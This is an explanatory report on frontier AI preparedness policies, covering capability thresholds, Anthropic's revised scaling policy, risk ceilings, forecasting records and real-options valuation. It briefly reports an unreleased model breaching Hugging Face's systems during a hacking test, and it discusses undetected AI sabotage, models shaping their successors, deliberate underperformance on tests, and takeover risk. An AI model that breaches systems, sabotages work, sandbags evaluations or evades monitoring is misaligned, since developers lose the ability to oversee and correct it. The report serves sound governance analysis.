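# Frontier AI preparedness policies that limit exposure without relying on forecasts

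## What frontier AI preparedness policies do, and where they depend on forecasts

A frontier AI preparedness policy is a developer's or government's written rules for handling severe risks from the most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars. Most of these policies name a dangerous ability in advance and require safeguards once a model has it. They therefore depend on judgements about which abilities will matter, how soon they will arrive and how likely harm is. Some methods from finance, engineering and long-range planning may reduce this dependence, either by limiting the damage a failure could do or by keeping open the ability to change course.

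### Models, compute and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can perform so many tasks that its developer cannot list every use and check each one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues judge the existing methods for anticipating misuse to be immature (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is attractive to regulate because people can count it. Rules tied to training compute alone will probably miss some of what matters. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points to large recent gains from work done after the main training run and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers.

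A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. Internal use means the developer itself runs the model, including for AI research, before or without releasing it. In an ordinary public release, customers send requests over the internet to copies on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests and switch the model off. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with the hardware can then run or retrain the model.

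Internal use of a model can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The model was taking a test of its hacking ability at the time.

### The if-then rule

METR, a nonprofit evaluator that proposed frontier AI preparedness policies in 2023, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability. When a model reaches one, the policy requires specified safeguards.

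Biological weapons are the simplest example. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have security controls against theft of the weights and safeguards against misuse, both to a set standard. The next level, Critical, applies if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can run the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without a human. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contains a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The matching safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests and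 answers), fewer restrictions for vetted users, and bounties for outsiders who find ways to bypass the protections.

In OpenAI's version, the company first runs automated tests on a model, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee of company leaders reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report that matches each route to harm with a safeguard and assesses the remaining risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

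This routine doesn't require anyone to predict when an ability will appear, because the rule is to act once it does. It still depends on forecasts in four places.

### Where the forecasts enter

Developers have to name a dangerous capability before a model has it. OpenAI tracks a capability when it can identify a plausible path to severe harm, can measure the capability, and expects the harm to be both new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Developers applying tests like these can reasonably reach different lists. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025. Because capabilities must be measurable, a danger that nobody can yet test for does not qualify, however severe it might be. OpenAI keeps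 a separate research list for some of these dangers, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

Regulators have also included this kind of foresight in their requirements. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached, which means describing a danger that none of their models yet poses. OpenAI (2026) addresses both sets of requirements in a separate governance document and keeps its voluntary policy as the foundation.

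Policies must also define how much ability is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. To choose between those readings, a developer must roughly estimate how many people would try and how many would get through the remaining steps, which requires predictions about people as much as about software. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. Its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records a rewording in April 2026, because readers could take a "doubling" to refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, and a revision in May of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy itself that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which tests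 will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then suffice.

The third forecast concerns lead time, the interval between deciding on a safeguard and having it working. An if-then rule protects people only if the safeguard is ready when a model gains the ability, so OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI also expected to revise its policy before any model reached the Critical level.

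This expectation was tested by a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI was still defining those controls on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was on hold, many Astra workloads were waiting to move to safer environments, and the policy itself needed extending. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had decided that the model did meet the threshold and that the new safeguards were good enough. The company released Astra two days later, on the date of its *Safety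 overview* (2026), and at first restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

The rule had some effect here, because OpenAI delayed work that it wanted to do. But OpenAI wrote the stricter requirements after the warning, and 27 days passed between the first announcement and public release. An if-then rule does not guarantee that a missing safeguard will take only weeks to build. If it had taken a year, the company would have faced a much harder choice.

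Developers make the last forecast when they infer a model's real ability from its test scores. A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better tools and techniques. Developers also extrapolate from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on practice hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, which is a sensible precaution but also a forecast.

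Anthropic's record shows how hard the inference can be. Its first policy called for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger them well before it became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and relied instead on observation and rough estimates. By February 2026 it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. A later version of that threshold counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause of much of it.

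In November 2026 Anthropic declared that threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the stock-market filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, just below the threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. Zinner also gives the best reason for letting expectations count: by the time a trend in test scores reveals faster progress, the research that caused it has already happened, so a developer that waits for the measurement acts late. But a developer that acts on expectation asks outsiders to trust a forecast, and the filing did not disclose which models Anthropic had in mind or when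 it expected them. Smooth extrapolation may also fail, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in ability with scale among the limits of its assessment.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For houses on a flood plain, the hazard is how often the river floods and how high it rises. Exposure is what is in the water's path, and vulnerability is how much damage a given depth of water does to what it reaches.

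Suppose the plain holds 100 houses worth £200,000 each, so £20 million is exposed. If half a metre of water does £50,000 of damage to each house, a flood that deep costs £5 million. The average yearly loss is £50,000 if such a flood comes once in a hundred years, and £250,000 if it comes once in twenty. The council can reduce the hazard by building a dam upstream, or the vulnerability by requiring raised floors. Or it can reduce the exposure by allowing only 40 houses. The river then cannot destroy more than £8 million of housing, even if the hydrologists have the odds badly wrong.

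The cap on houses is an exposure limit, a ceiling that doesn't depend on an estimate of probability. For an AI system, exposure means how much harm a failure or misuse could do, however likely that is. It depends partly on which networks, accounts and machines the system can reach. OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction among its safeguards: alignment work makes harmful actions less likely, while security measures limit what a model can access or affect. The comparison with houses is weaker for biological misuse. A developer can restrict what a hacking agent touches, but a pathogen that one user made with a model's help could spread to people who have never used AI. Restricting access to the model then makes the disaster less likely but does little to reduce its size.

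### Deep uncertainty and irreversible steps

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability and severity of harm, a definition that Ziosi and colleagues take from international standards. This definition suits cases where the odds are known, such as rolls of dice or floods on a river with a century of gauge readings. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes.

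Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Xavier reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up scenarios for AI up to 2030 that ranged from a plateau to acceleration. It assigned them no probabilities and found too little evidence to exclude any. Progress during 2026 has made the slower scenarios look less likely, but it has not settled how much harm the faster ones would cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. Forecasters can still estimate the odds for each course of action, but that takes many more estimates, and the parties can dispute every link between an action and its result.

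Developers can tolerate more uncertainty when mistakes are easy to correct. An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo without unacceptable harm or effort. Publishing a model's weights is the standard example, since the developer cannot recall the copies. AI Lab Watch considers misuse in biology and hacking relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's own computers, because small abuses would probably come to light before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is good when harm grows gradually and visibly. It is weak when the first serious misuse starts an epidemic, which withdrawing the model would not stop, or when nobody notices the damage. Anthropic expects that irreversible sabotage by an AI system would generally go unnoticed.

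### What "without forecasts" can mean

Every policy depends on some beliefs about the future, but it might not need dates or probabilities. A council that caps building on a flood plain need not know when or how often the river will rise, but it must know that the danger is water and roughly where the water would go. Likewise, OpenAI designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload could not, by itself, open a way to the internet. The engineers had to recognize that a break-in could happen and spread along a network, but they didn't need to estimate its probability. Xavier similarly wants public institutions to have rules that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up.

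There are four competing positions on how far preparedness policies should reduce their reliance on forecasts. Defenders of capability thresholds would keep the if-then rule and improve the risk estimates behind it. Real-options analysts put a value on the right to expand, delay or abandon a project later, and would give up some benefit now to keep that right. Info-gap analysts look for the choice that tolerates the largest error in a best estimate while still meeting a stated requirement. Advocates of fixed exposure limits would cap what a system could harm and keep that cap regardless of how likely anyone thinks the harm is.

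## The case for capability thresholds and better risk estimates

Safeguards require money and staff time, and they reduce sales. The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers shouldn't have to adopt safeguards before there is evidence of a danger. Under a biology threshold, a developer needs no safeguards for a model that can't help anyone make a pathogen, and has to add them only when a later model can. A fixed cap would restrict both models equally.

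The if-then form also lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive accept the same rule. Someone who thinks they are decades away can accept it because it will impose little burden until then, and someone who expects them next year can accept it because it will soon apply. Thresholds were therefore an early attempt to rely less on forecasting.

Defenders add that claims about what a model can do are easier to check than claims about risk. Researchers can recruit novices, give half of them access to a model, and see whether that half gets further in the laboratory. They cannot run a similar experiment to find out whether the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 2% or 20%.

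When Anthropic wrote the first policy of this kind in September 2023, it expected the policy to make its own teams finish safeguards before a launch, and it expected rivals to copy the idea. It also thought that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. It left the safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined because it found them hard to specify for models several generations away, and it hoped that by the time those models arrived, governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company.

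Anthropic's capability-threshold policy partly worked, and its effects were large for a voluntary document. Anthropic developed better classifiers to meet the policy's standard on chemical and biological misuse, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies.

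### A ceiling on estimated risk

A capability threshold applies regardless of how carefully a company handles its model. Two developers may have equally capable models even though only one monitors what its model does. Some people therefore want governments to limit the risk itself. One such proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. Shortly before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development.

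The group also offers simpler measures, such as quotas on how companies use their computing power, but it regards these as proxies for lowering risk. Under its preferred regime, the government would appoint several independent assessors and give each the same access as a company employee. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a given company's operations cause an irreversible AI takeover within a specified period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling. The assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come well after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is harder to agree on.

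The figure of about 1% a month comes from an illustration. The group supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. It puts the chance of takeover in that period at 75%, and supposes that the regime could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42%. The early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones, so the group would set the ceiling for any single month above the 1% average.

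This ceiling reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone, and the group itself calls it enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a risk of 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate. A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. If the safeguards stretched the same period to 30 months, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would accumulate a total risk of about 60%, so the regulator would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the schedule lengthened.

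This regime is attractive because a company could stay under the ceiling by any method that works. It might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model it caught trying to shape its successor. It could move faster if it had strong evidence of safety. The regime would also slow companies most in the late stages, when the group thinks delay is most valuable. A constant quota on computing power would cause most of its delay earlier, when models are less capable.

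The group lists serious weaknesses in the regime. It needs competent assessors, and companies would press them for favourable numbers. A hostile government could also punish a company it disliked, because nobody can prove that such a judgement was biased. One METR assessment that the group cites contains no numerical risk estimates.

It would also be very hard to tell whether the assessors were any good. A company has a 99% chance of operating for a year without a disaster if the true risk is 0.1% a month, an 89% chance if it is 1%, and a 54% chance if it is 5%. A year without a disaster therefore does little to distinguish between these risk levels, and a single disaster could be irreversible. A ceiling on estimated risk depends more on forecasts than a capability threshold does, because it requires a probability for events that nobody has observed.

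### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic described its original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the history of an exception to this commitment. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the pause to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

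Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Testing still led Anthropic to apply the safeguards as a precaution. But its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act, and testing mostly failed to create agreement outside the company.

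The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any policy that promises to impose no burden until a danger is near has this problem, since the whole burden arrives at once and the company that will bear it decides whether the danger is near.

Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It doubted that a single company could build the strongest safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

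The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as a firm commitment, but now only recommends security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

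Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that a published admission of high risk would provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own rules and cite Anthropic as an excuse. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

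They defend the policy by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing, and fallen behind. Or it could have used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an open change to either option. They also value the Risk Reports because the reports cover models that the company uses only internally, as well as those it releases.

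This is a fair defence of dropping a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, but a weaker defence of what replaced it. Williams and Freund suggest unconditional commitments that would have placed little burden on the company and would not depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the dropped commitment among reasons to doubt the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the revision as necessary flexibility. Amodei also pointed to measures that had cost Anthropic sales, including strict biological safeguards. Those lost sales are a real cost, but flexibility benefits the company that has it more than it benefits outsiders, who cannot plan around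 it.

The difference began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. The old policy would have required Anthropic, at an earlier stage of automation, to show in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, passing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the stronger form of threshold, which requires a halt to development at the Critical level, and the company delayed work when Astra approached that level.

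### What outside reviewers could confirm

Without a pause commitment, much more depends on whether the Risk Reports are right. The second, from August 2026, covers the models of February to July. Anthropic based its argument about misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, on a series of claims whose likelihood it rated in words. For example, it judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown. It inferred this from experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and direct assessments of the current models.

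*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, notes that two of the four risk ratings rose between the first report and the second. Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A better forecast of the models' abilities would not have caught this gap, because the company had already recognized the danger and required a safeguard, but the safeguard was flawed.

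In October, METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, using only the company's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

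Limited ability is a good reason not to worry about a model, but it stops applying as models improve, and fewer tests can still show when that happens. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged from the wider trend, and from a little extra evidence that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By August, according to ai.rud.is, models had also saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, scoring too high for the tests to show which model was better. A risk estimate that rests on limited ability depends on the same capability tests as a threshold, so it has the same weaknesses.

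More access helps outside reviewers assess risk, within limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A legal ceiling on risk would make a company's right to continue depend on judgements made under these conditions.

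### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a simpler measure on 30 November 2026. They suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This is still an if-then rule, but its condition is a single measure of general capability instead of a list of dangerous skills.

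The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or fragment of a word, assigns a probability to what comes next. If it gave the fragments that actually followed the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> ).

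A model that gives three successive fragments of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each one from four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Evaluators can compute it on any suitable text without recruiting novices, waiting for a laboratory, or guessing in advance which skill will prove dangerous.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limits on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so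 a developer could stay under the limit while building a more dangerous system.

That objection is strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it alongside others. The AI Futures Project would track capability with a combined index of many tests, keep some of the tests private, and have auditors look for models trained to underperform. But a combined index brings back the need to choose which abilities to include. On any scale, someone must also decide what score is too high, and a score alone doesn't measure the associated harm.

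### The forecasting record

People can check past forecasts of AI progress against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

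| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
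| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most. Some shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. The Cybench error matters more for preparedness because OpenAI's thresholds cover hacking.

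Errors that mostly run in one direction support continuing to forecast, because a consistent bias is easier to correct than random error. Todd identifies two causes. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On the curve he describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

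The correction has limits, though, because many of the misses share a cause, the persistence of the faster trend. That makes them closer to one large error than to many separate ones. A forecaster who now makes every predicted date earlier will be too early if progress slows. Todd already thinks one of his forecasts may prove too high, his median of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

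The scored forecasts also concern test results and sales. Todd finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though the models improved much faster than they had predicted. There is no comparable series of outcomes for catastrophic harm, so nobody can tell from the FrontierMath results whether an estimate of 1% a month is ten times too high or ten times too low.

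The record therefore supports correcting capability forecasts, but lends little support to precise estimates of catastrophic risk. The correction matters for a threshold policy because an underestimate can leave a safeguard unfinished when it is needed. In August 2025, Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. A developer that had timed its safeguards to that forecast would have been more than three years late. Starting earlier would have meant paying for safeguards before knowing when they would be needed. A better forecast can reduce that uncertainty, but it does not show how much starting early is worth.

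## Real-options analysis: how it values waiting and flexibility

A developer that starts on safeguards early, or holds back part of a release, gives something up now to be able to respond later. Real-options analysis is a set of methods for valuing that ability. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step later.

A real option resembles a financial call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder profits by buying if the share rises above that price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, credits Stewart Myers with coining the term in 1977 for investments, such as factories and research projects, that a company can adjust as it learns.

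### Irreversible choices

Economists had reached a similar idea three years earlier, while studying whether to develop wild land. Cost-benefit analysts usually compared the expected benefits of developing the land and preserving it, and recommended the option with the larger benefits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison favours development too much when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about the land's value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

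An example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, shows where the error comes from. A government can preserve a forest now and decide later whether to turn it into farmland. Keeping the forest yields total benefits of 320 if it proves to hold valuable genetic information, but only 60 if the information proves nearly worthless. Clearing it later yields 140 in either case.

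Suppose both outcomes are equally likely. A government that preserves the forest now but must also fix its later plan today would keep the forest for good, and expect (320 + 60)/2 = 190. If it can learn the forest's value before deciding, it will keep a valuable forest and clear a worthless one, and expect (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The extra 40 comes entirely from learning before the choice. Environmental economists call it the quasi-option value:

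quasi-option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear]).

E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The quasi-option value can't be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

Waiting has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the decision-maker learns more while waiting. If the government already knew what the forest was worth, it would learn nothing by waiting. If it could cheaply restore a cleared forest, it could clear the land now and correct any mistake. And if nobody studies the forest in the meantime, the government will later face the same choice with the same information.

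Real-options analysis doesn't always favour waiting. In climate policy, as the OECD points out, governments can't recover money they have spent on cutting emissions, but they can't reverse the warming either. A government that waits keeps the option of not spending the money but loses the option of preventing some of the warming, so an analyst has to count both.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

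### The widget factory

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) applied the same reasoning to companies. Suppose a company can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now is worth $300 after subtracting the cost of the factory. The usual rule is to invest whenever this net value is positive.

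If the company waits a year, it gives up the first widget but can avoid building if the price falls. If the price rises, the factory will be worth $1,650, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (1,650 − 800)/1.1, or about $386. Building now would gain only $300, so the ability to wait is worth $86. Building now would also mean giving up the $386 option, which Pindyck counts as part of the factory's cost. The full cost is then $1,186, more than the factory's $1,100 value.

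The company should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting a year would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. At the original cost of $800, it should build at once only if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. Below that figure it should wait, so it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 40% or 70%.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) brought this approach to a wide audience. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally the same as the quasi-option value Arrow and Fisher had found earlier, because the right to postpone an investment is valuable only if the investor learns by waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) identified a difference that Fisher had missed. Quasi-option value measures what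 learning adds for someone who is going to wait anyway, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net gain from being able to wait, after the costs of delay. Waiting can therefore be a mistake even when learning is valuable, if the delay costs more than the information is worth.

### Delaying, staging, expanding, switching and abandoning

Trigeorgis's *Real Options* uses an oil project to illustrate the main kinds of flexibility. A company with a one-year lease on promising land can delay drilling until it knows more about the oil price. If it explores first, then builds roads, then a processing plant, it can stop after any stage. It can design the plant so that it can expand production if prices rise. A refinery that can run on oil, gas or electricity lets the company switch to whichever is cheapest. If prices collapse, the company can abandon the project and sell the equipment.

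Each option adds a choice to the valuation. If continuing a project is worth V and its equipment would sell for A, a company that can abandon the project has the larger of V and A. If the company can expand production by a fraction x at a cost of I, the option pays xV − I when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. An analyst can't always add these values together, because the options interact. For example, a company that has sold its plant can no longer expand it.

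Projects come with some flexibility, and a company can pay for more. For example, a refinery that accepts several fuels costs more to build, and the company should pay the difference only if it is likely enough to switch fuels.

Paying for a project in stages can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Wang (2005), in *Real Options "in" Projects and Systems Design*, describes a technology that costs $100 to start and $1,100 to complete a year later. A year after that, the owner can license it for either $2,000 or $100, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, an owner who commits to both payments at the start expects to lose $232. An owner who pays the first $100, then continues only if the results point to the $2,000 licence, expects to gain $226. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, but the second owner can avoid paying $1,100 for a licence worth $100.

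### Pricing an option from the market

Analysts can value an option by finding traded assets that would produce the same payments. The option should cost the same as those assets, because otherwise a trader could make a risk-free profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one.

In Trigeorgis' example, an oil project is worth $100 million today and costs $104 million to build, so a company that builds it now loses $4 million. In a year the project will be worth $180 million if the oil price rises and $60 million if it falls. If the company can wait a year and still build for $104 million, its option will pay $76 million after a rise and nothing after a fall.

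Now suppose that the shares of another oil company always move in exact proportion to the project's value. An investor buys $63.3 million of these shares, borrowing $35.2 million at 8%. If the value rises, the shares are worth $114 million, and the investor keeps $76 million after repaying $38 million in principal and interest. If it falls, the shares are worth $38 million, which just covers the repayment. The investor receives the same payments as the option's owner in both cases, so the option is worth what the investor put in, about $28 million.

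This calculation doesn't use the probability that the oil price will rise. Trigeorgis sets it at 50%, but people who disagreed about it would get the same answer if they agreed on the two possible values and the current share price. This appeals to anyone who wants to depend less on forecasts, because the market price already combines many investors' views of the odds.

The method works only if some traded asset, or mix of assets, tracks the risk. Pindyck expected this to hold for most commodities, but perhaps not for a new product unrelated to existing ones. Dixit and Pindyck gave research projects with hard-to-predict results as another case where it might not hold.

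It clearly fails for the danger from a frontier AI model, because no share price moves in proportion to the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. A developer's share price also depends on its sales, its rivals and interest rates. Even if investors understood the danger perfectly, the price would leave out most of the harm, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and most of the people killed in an epidemic would own no shares in the company.

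Valuing a project by a poorly matched traded asset can reverse a decision. Borison considers a company that could buy a gas field for $175 million, or a two-year option on it for $20 million. Based on the share price of a similar gas producer, the field is worth $157 million and the option $19 million, so the company should buy neither. Using the company's own estimates instead, the field is worth $322 million and the company should buy it. A decision tree also favours buying, with an expected gain of $299 million. The gap comes partly from different estimates of the amount of gas and partly from different discount rates, both of which market pricing was supposed to supply.

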